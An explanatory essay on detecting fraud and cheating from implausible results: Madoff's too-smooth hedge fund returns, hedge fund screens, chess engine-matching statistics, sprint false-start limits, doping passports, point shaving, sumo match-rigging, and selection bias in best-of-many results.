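1. Buy 40 to 50 shares that together track the S&P 100, an index of large American companies.
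2. Buy put options on the index. These pay out if the index ends below an agreed level, the strike price, so they limit the loss.
3. Sell call options on the index. The fund has to pay their buyer if the index ends above a higher strike price, so it gives up any gain beyond that level. The money from the calls pays for most of the puts.

Suppose the index starts the month at 100, the puts have a strike price of 95 and the calls 105. Ignoring dividends and the price of the options, the results are:

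| Index at the end of the month | Change in the index | Change in the fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | −15% | −5% |
| 97 | −3% | −3% |
| 103 | +3% | +3% |
| 115 | +15% | +5% |

The options have no effect while the index is between 95 and 105, so the fund gains or loses whatever the market does. With the average return and volatility of US shares from 1990 to 2008, the index would stay in that range in about three months out of four. A fund that follows this strategy every month will therefore have many small losses.

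Moving the strike prices closer together makes the fund smoother but also lowers its return. If both are equal to the current index level, the puts cancel every loss and the calls give away every gain, so the fund earns exactly the interest rate on Treasury bills. Goetzmann and colleagues, whose work on option strategies came up in connection with inflated Sharpe ratios, derived the best possible compromise. If S is the market's expected return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility, then over T years

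highest Sharpe ratio = √(e^(S² × T) − 1)

Bernard and Boyle use an expected return of 10%, a risk-free rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, so S is 0.3. Over one year the limit is 0.307, and holding the index gives about 0.29, so options can improve the ratio only slightly. The formula assumes standard option pricing and no skill at choosing shares or timing the market.

### What the strategy would have earned

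Bernard and Boyle also simulated the strategy with real market data for the 215 months from December 1990 to October 2008. Each month, their imaginary investor held the S&P 500, bought puts 5% below its level and sold calls 5% above it.

| | Annual return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.66 |
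| S&P 500 | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.35 |

Madoff's average return was plausible, but his returns varied far too little. Even the simulated Sharpe ratio of 0.66 was too high, since it is nearly twice the market's. The first simulation priced puts and calls as if investors expected the same volatility for both, but in practice puts cost more because they protect against a crash. With realistic option prices, the simulated return fell by about five percentage points a year, to only about two points above Treasury bills.

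The returns also moved too little with the market. Under Bernard and Boyle's assumptions, a fund with strike prices equally far above and below the index must have a correlation of more than 0.73 with the index, but Fairfield Sentry's was 0.3.

Skill at picking stocks or timing the market could in theory explain the gap. Bernard and Boyle cite a study by Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang in which a collar matched Madoff's results after the researchers added 8.5% a year for brilliant stock-picking. But someone who could pick stocks that well would hardly need to spend so much on protection. A trader who timed the market instead, making one bet a month, would need to be right about 86% of the time to get a Sharpe ratio of 2.47, under the assumptions used earlier to convert accuracy into profit.

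A better performance measure would not have helped. Bernard and Boyle tried one that Goetzmann and colleagues designed so that managers couldn't inflate it with options. Fairfield Sentry still scored highest, with the equivalent of an extra 6% a year at no risk, because the measure assumes the reported returns are true.

### Three losing months in 87

Harry Markopolos, who worked for a firm that sold a similar product, had reached the same conclusion years earlier. The firm's marketing department wanted to copy Madoff's returns, but he thought this was impossible. In a 2001 submission to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), he set out three possibilities: Madoff was extremely talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from something other than the advertised strategy, or the fund was a Ponzi scheme.

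The record that Markopolos examined had three losing months out of 87, while the market had 26. In August 1998 the S&P 500 fell by 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. Markopolos compared the returns with those of his own firm's product, which had earned about two-thirds of the market's return with one-third of the risk. Madoff claimed 80% of the market's return, also with one-third of the risk. That difference alone was modest, and a better trader might have achieved it.

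Markopolos's argument about the options market was much harder to answer. A collar needs puts and calls that cover the full value of the shares held. On 2 May 2000, all the outstanding S&P 100 calls on the Chicago exchange covered $7.9 billion of shares, and all the puts covered $9.5 billion. Markopolos estimated that Madoff was running between $3 billion and $7 billion or more. However skilled he was, Madoff would have needed about a third of the outstanding contracts at $3 billion and most of them at $7 billion.

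The argument did not rule out that Madoff traded options privately with banks. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (May 2001) reported that he claimed to do almost all of his options trading this way. Hedgeweek's *SEC did not properly investigate Madoff's trading, says inspector general* describes internal emails from 2003 in which employees at another hedge fund examined this claim. Customers' statements showed that his options trades always made money, so the banks on the other side would always have lost money, and no bank would keep making such trades. In a separate complaint that year, a hedge fund manager reported asking some of the largest brokers about the $8 billion to $10 billion in options that Madoff supposedly traded, and they had not seen that volume.

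### What a Sharpe ratio could show in 2001

The 2001 article reported a Sharpe ratio of 3.4 for Fairfield Sentry from July 1989 to February 2001, higher than Bernard and Boyle's figure for the longer period. It was the best of the 41 funds in one database that had reported throughout that time. The fund lost money in four of the 139 months, and never more than 0.55% in a month.

But it ranked only tenth by Sharpe ratio among the 423 funds with a five-year record, so someone investigating funds in that order would have looked at nine others first. It ranked 240th by return. Madoff pointed out that his returns were far below those of the best-known managers, which made them seem modest to anyone who looked only at the average.

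More than a dozen traders, consultants and fund executives told the magazine anonymously that they couldn't see how Madoff produced his returns. Most doubted the smoothness of the returns rather than their average. Some suspected that he was using income from his large share-dealing business to subsidise bad months. Each of Madoff's answers would have been reasonable for a real fund. He said that the returns only looked smooth because people saw monthly figures, that the strategy suited a bull market, and that others lacked his technology and trading operation.

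### Why the warnings failed

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and knew of two press articles about him, according to its inspector general (Kotz 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The agency carried out two investigations and three examinations related to Madoff's investment business, but none of them verified his trades with an independent third party.

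The SEC came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 it wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, the central depository where American shares are held, but got them from Madoff instead. One team later drafted a request for trading data from the brokers' regulator but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review. An official asked the institution that supposedly cleared the trades about the feeder funds' activity and was told there had been none. Enforcement staff asked the brokers' regulator whether Madoff held any options on a certain date and were told he did not. Nobody followed up on either reply.

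The examiners in 2004 and 2005 were mostly looking for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers' orders. This was Markopolos's second possibility, and it would have meant that the profits were real. When they asked about the volume of options, Madoff said he no longer used them. His whole strategy depended on options, but according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, the examiners dropped the question.

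SEC staff also distrusted Markopolos, the main source. He had asked about a reward, and an examiner dismissed him in an SEC email (2005) as being "on a fishing expedition". Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes another investigator's "qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". Staff didn't need to trust him, because anyone could check the number of options with the exchange.

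The failed examinations made matters worse. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors about them, and the lack of charges reassured those investors. The 2003 emails were written by employees of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Varma's *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies* describes how some of the fund's staff wanted to sell their whole stake, while others took comfort from the fact that Madoff had survived an SEC investigation. They ended up selling half of the stake.

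### Patterns in monthly returns

Most funds don't reveal enough about their strategy for a calculation like Bernard and Boyle's. Regulators can still look for patterns that invented or adjusted returns tend to have. Bollen and Pool (2012) tested a set of these patterns as warning signs in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*.

One flag is for too few losses. A fund triggers it if there is less than a 10% chance of getting the number of losses it reported, according to Bilney (2013), who summarised the study for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Fairfield Sentry's record up to 2001 is a rough illustration. The fund reported an average monthly return of about 1.15%, with a standard deviation of about 0.87%. If returns followed a normal distribution, about 12 or 13 of the 139 months would show a loss, and the chance of four or fewer would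 be about 0.4%. The record therefore had too few losses even for a fund with returns as steady as it claimed.

A related flag is a shortage of reported returns just below zero. The finance researchers Dimmock and Gerken note in a paper on misreporting that hedge funds as a group report far more small gains than small losses, and that this pattern reverses the next month. We would expect this if some managers report a loss of 0.1% as a gain of 0.1% and then have to make up the difference.

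Another flag is a return that is unrelated to any benchmark. Almost every real strategy is exposed to something, such as share prices, interest rates or the price of oil, whereas made-up numbers need not be. But funds that succeed in cancelling out their exposure to the market will also trigger this flag.

Smoothness shows up as serial correlation, meaning that one month's return helps predict the next. Suppose a manager reports the average of this month's true return and last month's. If the true returns are independent, the reported ones have a serial correlation of 0.5. Their standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so the Sharpe ratio rises by 41% without any extra profit. An honest fund can produce the same pattern if it owns assets that rarely trade, such as private loans, because their estimated values lag behind the market. O'Reilly's *Detecting Abnormal Return Patterns* notes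 that researchers disagree about which explanation to infer.

Finally, people who invent numbers tend to repeat themselves, so Bollen and Pool counted repeated returns, returns of exactly zero and repeated pairs of returns, and checked whether the last digits were evenly distributed. Some repetition happens by chance, especially in steady funds. Over 60 months of returns rounded to 0.01%, a fund with a monthly standard deviation of 4% should have about one pair of months with identical returns, while a fund with a standard deviation of 0.7%, close to Madoff's, should have about seven. Investigators therefore have to adjust the threshold for each fund's volatility, or the test will wrongly flag steady funds.

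These patterns can be visible long before anyone is charged. Vanderbilt University's *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012) gives the example of AIJ, a Japanese company that claimed to have earned 241% for investors since 2002. An industry newsletter called its returns "unnaturally stable" in 2009, three years before the scandal.

### How many frauds the screens catch

Bollen and Pool collected returns for 8,770 funds between 1994 and 2008, including 195 problem funds that had been named in SEC actions or investor lawsuits. They separated reporting violations, such as theft, overvaluation and Ponzi schemes, from trading violations such as insider trading. Insider trading is illegal, but its returns are real, so there is no reason to expect them to look invented.

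*Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2010) reports that one flag, returns unrelated to any benchmark, applied to 51% of the funds charged with reporting violations but also to 23% of the funds with no charges. The flag is weak evidence, since it is only about twice as common among charged funds.

Bollen and Pool got better results by adding the flags into a single score. Almost half of the funds charged with reporting violations scored above the 90th percentile of the uncharged funds. At that threshold, the score would flag about 860 uncharged funds and fewer than 100 charged with reporting violations, so most of the alarms would be false if all the uncharged funds were honest.

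Bollen suggests in Vanderbilt University's *How to Catch a Hedge Fund Cheater* (2011) that a few of the flagged funds may be frauds that nobody has charged yet, in which case the actual false alarm rate is lower than the measured one. But if strange returns led investigators to some of the problem funds, the measured detection rate is higher than it would be for frauds in general. Reporting to the databases is also voluntary, so a dishonest manager can stay out of them.

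Dimmock and Gerken (2011), in *Finding Bernie Madoff*, looked for signs of fraud in Form ADV instead of in returns. Investment advisers registered with the SEC must disclose past legal violations and conflicts of interest on this form. The sample covered 13,853 advisers from 2001 to 2006, including managers of mutual funds and pensions as well as hedge funds. Dimmock and Gerken searched SEC cases up to 2010 for frauds that had harmed clients. They dated each fraud by when it happened instead of when it came to light, so that they could test whether a form filed before the fraud could have predicted it.

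Excluding the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the frauds and more than 40% of the money lost. For theft alone, it would have avoided 27.4% of cases. Because few firms commit fraud, flagging 5% of all firms means a false alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, the forms were about as informative as Bollen and Pool's score. They are also available in advance, while a return pattern appears only once the manager has started to misreport.

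The results of such studies depend heavily on how they define a problem firm. Dimmock and Gerken looked at 126 advisers that an earlier study had classed as problems because they or their affiliates had a past violation. Only six had committed the kind of fraud that harms clients. A screen that is good at finding "problem" firms could therefore still be poor at finding frauds like Madoff's.

### The SEC's 3% yardstick

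After the Madoff fraud, the SEC set up its own screen, the Aberrational Performance Inquiry. Robert Khuzami, then its head of enforcement, told Congress in March 2011 that the agency was looking for hedge funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%. In December 2011 it announced fraud cases against three advisory firms and six individuals, alleging misconduct that included inflated valuations and false returns. By October 2012 the inquiry had led to seven cases.

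Those cases show that the screen can find real misconduct, but the SEC did not publish how many funds it had flagged. The screen was excellent if it flagged ten funds, but if it flagged 500, nearly all of them may have been good or lucky. Suppose a fund has no skill and its annual return differs from the index with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. It has a 38% chance of beating the index by at least three points in one year, and a 0.8% chance of doing so five years in a row. Among 8,770 such funds, about 70 would do so by luck alone.

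In *What's an Honest Hedge Fund Manager to do*, Harrington complained that the inquiry seemed to penalise outperformance, which is what investors pay hedge funds for. An inquiry takes up an honest manager's time and leads to legal fees, though it is not a penalty.

The 3% test would also have missed Madoff if the SEC had used it alone. In Markopolos's figures for 1993 to 1999, Madoff reported returns of 15.6% a year, while the S&P 500 returned 19.6%. Over the longer period that Bernard and Boyle studied, his reported returns beat the index by only one percentage point a year. The SEC would have had to check how smooth his returns were to catch him.

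### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, which had doubts about Madoff in 2003, runs a fund whose own results look impossible. In *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, the economist Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in its Medallion fund in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by 2018, before fees. That is a compound return of 63.3% a year for 31 years, with no losing years. Cornell found that exposure to the market didn't explain these returns, and he knew of no adequate explanation consistent with efficient markets.

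A limit on average returns would have flagged Medallion and cleared Madoff, whose returns were far lower but smoother. Medallion's annual returns before fees averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 32%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0. Madoff's feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry, had a ratio of 2.47, though the comparison is rough because Medallion's figure comes from annual returns and Fairfield Sentry's from monthly ones. Medallion also reportedly lost money in 17 of the 148 months from January 1993 to April 2005, or 11%, while Fairfield Sentry had reported losses in 3% of months up to 2001.

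Medallion and Madoff both refused to explain their methods in detail, so secrecy doesn't distinguish them. What we know of Medallion's method is at least compatible with its results. *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, quotes an executive saying that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. Under the assumptions used earlier, that accuracy implies a correlation of only about 0.012 between forecasts and outcomes. By Grinold's rule of thumb, the fund would then need (2/0.012)², or about 28,000, independent bets a year to reach a ratio of 2. Medallion makes far more trades than that, though many of them are related. The strategy Madoff described allowed perhaps a dozen decisions a year about when to enter the market.

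Medallion's cash flows also differ from those of a Ponzi scheme, which needs new deposits to pay the people who withdraw. Medallion stopped taking new outside investors in 1993, later bought out almost all of the existing ones, and pays out its profits to keep the fund at around $10 billion. A fund with invented profits would soon run out of cash if it did that. Someone with a real advantage would also normally charge for it, and Medallion's fees are among the highest in the industry. Madoff took only trading commissions and let the feeder funds keep the performance fees, which the hedge fund manager who complained in 2003 found suspicious.

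Outsiders have also seen Medallion's trades. In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee investigated how the fund reduced its taxes by trading through accounts at Deutsche Bank and Barclays, and in 2021 Renaissance's executives and investors agreed to settle the dispute for billions of dollars. By contrast, Madoff's own brokerage firm produced his clients' statements. According to Markopolos, a London investment firm asked to send in accountants and was told that only Madoff's brother could audit the performance. The firm still invested more than $200 million.

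## Detecting cheating from results in sport and games

Chess officials have more evidence than hedge fund investors do, because players record every move and anyone can compare the moves with those of a chess program, called an engine. Engines are far stronger than any human, so a player who secretly consults one will choose its moves more often than his own strength would explain. The ceiling on how often a player's moves should match the engine's therefore depends on how strong the player is.

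### Counting engine moves in chess

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who advises FIDE, the international chess federation, developed the best-known test for cheating in chess. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan (2025) says that a player rated near 2100, a strong amateur, should pick a chess engine's first choice about 50 times in 100 moves. The rate rises only from 39% for a rating of 1400 to 61% for 2800, the level of the world's best players. Over 100 moves the standard error is about five percentage points, so a 2100 player who matches the engine 65 times is three standard errors above expectation.

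That comparison is a screening test, which uses broad averages. The full test estimates the probability p that a player of that rating would find the engine's choice in each position, and then calculates

z = (number of matches − sum of p) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

At this stage, a high screening score often turns out to be the result of easier positions than usual. Suppose 40 of the 100 moves were so obvious that anyone would find them, and a 2100 player had a 37.5% chance of matching on each of the other 60. The expected number of matches is then 62.5 and the standard error is 3.75, so 65 matches give a z-score of only 0.7.

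In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), Regan fitted the model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019, then ran millions of trials on artificial "Frankenstein Players" to check whether honest scores followed a bell curve. He also lowers each z-score by 10–15% because moves in the same game are not fully independent.

### Why the threshold has to be so high

A bell curve gives the number of honest players who will reach each score by luck:

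| z-score | Honest results at or above it | Expected among 200,000 honest results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | about 4,500 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 270 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,486,914 | 0.06 |

FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so the last column covers about two years of chess. Regan estimates that between one player in 5,000 and one in 10,000 cheats in games played in person. At the lower rate, 200,000 results would include 20 by cheats. If all 20 scored above 3, they would be outnumbered by the 270 honest players who also did. With a threshold of 4, about three-quarters of the flagged players would be cheats if the test caught all 20 cheats, but only a quarter would be if it caught two.

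Regan therefore wants a score of about 5 before statistics alone can justify a verdict. The earlier slides *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* add "maybe 4.75 or 4.5". The exact figure matters less than choosing it before anyone sees the player's score. Regan suggests that a lower score can support other evidence if it is at least 2.5. If officials find a phone on a player, the relevant comparison is with the few honest players who carry one during a game, and hardly any of those would also reach 2.5 by luck.

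Cheating is much more common online. If 2% of players cheat, a group of 30,000 includes 600 cheats, and only about one honest player will score above 4. Regan puts the odds that a player who scores above 4 cheated at 600 to 1. He argues that these odds hold even if the test detects only a tenth of the cheats, because its false alarm rate would generally fall too. But if honest scores follow the bell curve, as the model is designed to ensure, the false alarm rate stays the same and the odds fall to 60 to 1.

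The screening scores seem to include more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. In 2023 Regan's screening gave a player rated in the 1400s a score equivalent to five standard errors, in an event where the player won only four points out of nine. On a bell curve, such a score would occur about once in 3.5 million results. Regan counts it as a natural outlier, and he insists that only the full test is suitable for judgements.

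A match count can also miss a careful cheat. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) points out that the count ignores the order of events within a game, so a player who uses an engine in the hardest positions and deliberately plays weaker moves in easy ones can keep a normal count. The paper's alternative method looks for accuracy that rises when positions become difficult, where honest players usually make more mistakes. Officials can also use it to check a player after every game without the repeated checks raising the false alarm rate. In simulations it caught 98% of blatant cheats but very few subtle ones. The simulations used the researchers' own assumptions about honest and assisted play, so the method still needs testing on real cases.

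### The Niemann case

On 4 September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the American teenager Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and made statements that, in the words of FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, "insinuated" that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating in unrated online games as a teenager but denied ever cheating in person.

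Regan analysed the Sinquefield Cup and 13 of Niemann's other in-person tournaments from the previous three years, and found no statistical evidence of cheating. Chess.com, which was involved in the dispute, reported that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Regan estimated 32 to 55, according to the site's article *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*. KEYT, a news outlet, quotes FIDE's finding that the online cheating had included rated games, contrary to what Niemann had said.

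Regan's result for the in-person games did not prove Niemann innocent, and TIME reports that Regan did not claim it did. Over 250 moves, one extra engine move raises the z-score by only about 0.15, yet a single hint at the critical moment could decide a game between grandmasters. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros* reports that the commission accepted Carlsen's argument on this point.

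The commission called the case "an in-between situation", in which a complaint can be well founded even if the suspect is not found guilty. It cleared Carlsen of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation but fined him €10,000 for withdrawing. Courts dismissed Niemann's lawsuit, and the parties then settled, according to Chess Arena's *Magnus Carlsen was found guilty and is fined with €10k*.

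FIDE treated another former world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, more harshly after he repeatedly accused other grandmasters of cheating in public. It suspended him for conduct that included bullying and "false or unjustified public accusations". He replied, as quoted by World Chess, that FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns" and trying to bring statistics into the debate. Amateur statistics can mislead when an accuser searches a player's games for a suspicious stretch and then calculates how unlikely it was. Regan's screening avoids this by counting moves 9 to 60 of every game.

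### The 0.100-second rule in athletics

Sprinting has the same limit on reaction time for every runner. A runner needs time to hear the gun and push against the starting blocks, so athletics treats a reaction faster than 0.100 seconds as a sign that the runner moved before hearing it. Sensors in the blocks measure the reaction time.

At the 2022 World Championships in Eugene, Oregon, officials disqualified the American hurdler Devon Allen from the 110-metre hurdles final for a recorded reaction time of 0.099 seconds. His time of 0.101 in the semi-final had been legal. "I know I didn't react until I heard the gun," he told reporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Eagles’ Devon Allen disqualified from 110 meter hurdles* (2022).

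Laboratory studies had already cast doubt on the limit. In 2007, Matthew Pain and Angela Hibbs measured nine athletes' reaction times in sprint starts, and five averaged less than 0.100 seconds in at least one set of conditions. They concluded that the part of a reaction to sound that depends on nerves and muscles can take less than 0.085 seconds. In a 2009 study for the sport's governing body, Paavo Komi and colleagues recommended lowering the limit to 0.080 or 0.085 seconds.

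Such fast times had been very rare in championship races, though. RunBlogRun (2022) quotes a count of reactions below 0.115 seconds in the men's 100 metres and 110-metre hurdles at World Championships:

| Championships | Reactions under 0.115 seconds |
| --- | --- |
| 2011 | 0 |
| 2013 | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2022 | 25 |

Reaction times measured in the laboratory and on the track can differ because they depend on how the equipment detects the start of movement. A system that responds only to a large push on the blocks will record a longer reaction time than one that detects the first small increase in force. A limit set for one system may therefore be wrong for another.

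The jump to 25 is far too large to be chance, and it seems unlikely that so many sprinters had started reacting faster. The same company had supplied the detection system throughout, but its settings or sensors may have changed. If the system in Eugene made times just 0.001 seconds too short, Allen's start was legal. *Was Devon Allen Screwed?* (2022), on the running website LetsRun, put the chance that he was wronged at 99.9% or more. The count supports the suspicion that the system was off, but it can't justify that much precision because it doesn't measure the error in Allen's own time.

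Athletics kept the 0.100-second limit but changed the procedure. the5krunner (2023), a blog, reports that from the 2023 World Championships a referee could let an athlete whose reaction time was just under the limit run "under protest" and argue the case afterwards. Juck, an athletics statistician, describes a narrower rule, which doesn't allow this if a fully working system detected the false start. Under that rule, Allen would probably still have missed the final.

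### Limits from an athlete's own history

A single limit for everyone works badly when healthy people differ widely. The athlete biological passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, instead compares each athlete's test results with their own earlier ones. Its blood module tracks measures such as haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and the share of red blood cells that are newly made. Transfusions and the hormone EPO change these measures even when a laboratory can't detect them directly.

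The calculation starts with the range for athletes in general and gives more weight to personal results as they accumulate. For a simplified example with invented but realistic numbers, suppose male athletes' average haemoglobin levels are centred on 148 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 8, and one athlete's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. For his first test, the range that should contain 99% of readings from undoped athletes is about 124 to 172. After five tests averaging 140, his range narrows to about 127 to 155. A reading of 160 would have been unremarkable in the first test but would now be flagged as too high.

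An honest athlete has about a 1% chance of falling outside the passport's 99% range on any one test, and a nearly 10% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tests. A reading outside the range therefore prompts a review but can't establish doping by itself. An expert who doesn't know the athlete's name first reviews the profile and considers causes such as altitude, illness or a badly handled sample. A case goes ahead only if a panel of three experts unanimously considers doping likely, and the panel must also consider the athlete's explanation.

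### The point-shaving dispute

In basketball, bookmakers set a point spread, the margin the favourite must exceed for bets on it to pay. If a team is favoured by 12 points and wins by 11, it has failed to "cover" the spread. A player on a strong team can therefore take a bribe to keep the margin down and still win the game, a crime called point shaving.

The economist Justin Wolfers looked for signs of this in 44,120 American college games played between 1989 and 2005. Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006) reports that favourites overall covered the spread 50.01% of the time. Teams favoured by 12 points or more did so only 48.37% of the time and narrowly missed covering far more often than weaker favourites. Wolfers inferred that about 6% of games with a strong favourite were fixed, or about 500 games in 16 years.

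Those figures imply about 8,300 games with a strong favourite, so 48.37% is about three standard errors below 50%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. But inferring fixing also required assuming that, in honest games, winning margins are distributed symmetrically around the point spread.

Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, tested this assumption on games that gamblers had little reason to fix because bookmakers offered no spread. They used published team ratings to estimate what the spreads would have been, and found much the same pattern. They also examined how spreads moved before games. If fixers were betting on the underdog, the pattern should be strongest where their money had reduced the spread, but it appeared whichever way the spread moved.

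The innocent explanation is that teams try to win, not to maximise the margin. A team that is 20 points ahead near the end holds the ball longer before shooting, so its opponent has fewer chances to catch up. It may also rest its best players. Both tactics reduce large leads and leave more final margins just below the spread.

Gregory (2017), in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?*, showed that such tactics could account for the size of the effect. He built a model in which both teams care only about winning, estimated it from the first halves of real games, and simulated the second halves. Wolfers's test still indicated point shaving in the simulated games with the largest spreads, at a rate statistically indistinguishable from his original estimate, even though none of the simulated games involved point shaving.

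Some evidence still suggests point shaving. In *Failing to Cover*, Diemer and Leeds found that results clustered on both sides of the outcome expected without corruption, which they considered consistent with point shaving by favourites and underdogs alike. The pattern disappeared in the season-ending national tournament, where players have more reason to win and more people are watching. *A case study in sports law analytics*, a review of the debate, argues that honest tactics can largely explain these results too. It also cites a study which found that strong favourites allowed their opponents fewer points than expected. A player at the centre of the 1994 Arizona State scandal had said that he shaved points mainly by slacking in defence, which should let opponents score more.

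The rebuttals undermine the 6% estimate but don't show that college games are clean. In October 2026 a Las Vegas bettor, Shane Hennen, pleaded guilty to bribery and fraud charges. Prosecutors said he had worked with others who bribed college players to underperform, and then bet heavily on those games (Field Level Media, *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes*, 2026). The same month, *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison* (Rybaltowski, 2026) reported the sentencing of another fixer, Jalen Smith. Unlike a slight asymmetry across thousands of results, evidence of bribes and bets can identify particular fixed games.

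### Sumo wrestlers who needed one more win

In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) also inferred cheating from a pattern in results, but their conclusion has held up much better. A top-division sumo wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament and rises in the rankings if he wins at least eight. Duggan and Levitt calculated that the eighth win was worth about 11 places, compared with about three for other wins. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses therefore has far more at stake on the last day than an opponent who already has eight wins.

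"Winning Isn't Everything: Corruption in Sumo Wrestling" analyzed more than 32,000 bouts from 1989 to 2000. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament and needs eight wins for a winning record. If every bout were an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight, but 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. Wrestlers who needed to win on the last day to reach eight did so about 25 percentage points more often than expected. Suppose they won every rigged bout and half of the others. If a share r of these last-day bouts were rigged, their success rate would be 0.5 + r/2, so an increase of 25 points implies that half of them were rigged.

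That estimate assumes the wrestlers weren't just trying harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for evidence that would distinguish effort from collusion. When a wrestler had won such a bout, he did about eight points worse than usual the next time he met the same opponent. His results were back to normal by the meeting after that. Extra effort would not explain the dip, but it makes sense if he was repaying a favour. The advantage also vanished when the opponent was competing for a prize, and in three tournaments that took place while the media were reporting on match-rigging.

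Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two wrestlers named as corrupt met, the win rate of the one who needed the win was 26 percentage points higher than usual. Bouts involving a wrestler named as clean showed no significant effect. Because the names came from people who knew the sport rather than from the results, they were a separate check on the statistical argument.

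Stronger evidence emerged in 2011, when police found text messages about rigged bouts on wrestlers' phones and some of those involved confessed. AsiaNews' *Corruption in sumo wrestling leads to tournament cancellation* reports that the Japan Sumo Association cancelled its spring tournament. The association eventually punished 23 people. The messages date from years after the bouts that Duggan and Levitt studied, so they confirm that wrestlers rigged matches but not the earlier estimate of how often they did so.

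Hori and Iwamoto's *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* then applied the same test to later bouts. Duggan and Levitt had already specified the test, so nobody could adjust it to suit the new results. Between 2000 and the scandal, the advantage was generally less than half its earlier size. After the scandal it was no longer detectable, although the eighth win still mattered. On average, the punished wrestlers had shown the pattern more strongly than the others, but this doesn't establish that the others were clean.

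The test also found no sign of cheating where cheating was unlikely, a check that Wolfers's test had failed. Wrestlers in the lower divisions earn little and rarely meet the same opponent in consecutive tournaments, so they can't easily buy or trade wins. They too gain a lot from a winning record, yet those who needed one more win did no better than expected. If effort explained the results at the top, it should have had a similar effect in the lower divisions. However, Hori and Iwamoto warn that their test can't show whether top wrestlers stopped rigging bouts after 2011 or became better at hiding it.

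## How good luck alone can look when only the best result is shown

By Regan's figures, about six of 200,000 honest chess results will reach a z-score of 4 by luck. Similarly, a researcher who makes many attempts and publishes only the best one can report a high score that is partly or wholly due to luck. That score is often well below the performance ceiling, so a ceiling can't expose this kind of cherry-picking. The right comparison is with the best score that luck alone would produce in the same number of attempts.

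### The expected best of many attempts

Suppose N attempts are equally good, and each measured score differs from the true value by an independent, normally distributed error. The chance that one error exceeds z standard errors falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The largest of N errors should lie near the level that one error in N exceeds, so e^(−z²/2) is about 1/N. Solving for z gives

expected best ≈ √(2 ln N) standard errors above the truth

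This rule is rough, especially for small N. It leaves out a factor that makes large errors rarer still, so its answers are always too high:

| Attempts | Expected best, in standard errors | √(2 ln N) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use the rule only as an upper bound. Their closer approximation is

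expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the distribution below it. For ten attempts it gives 1.57, close to the exact 1.54.

Most of the gain from picking the best result comes from the first few attempts. Going from one attempt to ten adds 1.5 standard errors, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.6.

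### A hundred worthless trading strategies

The annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard error of about 1/√(years of data), or 0.45 for a five-year backtest. If a researcher tests 100 independent strategies like this, the best should have a ratio about 2.51 standard errors above zero, or 1.1, which is three times the long-run ratio of the US stock market. With only one year of data, the best would have a ratio of about 2.5.

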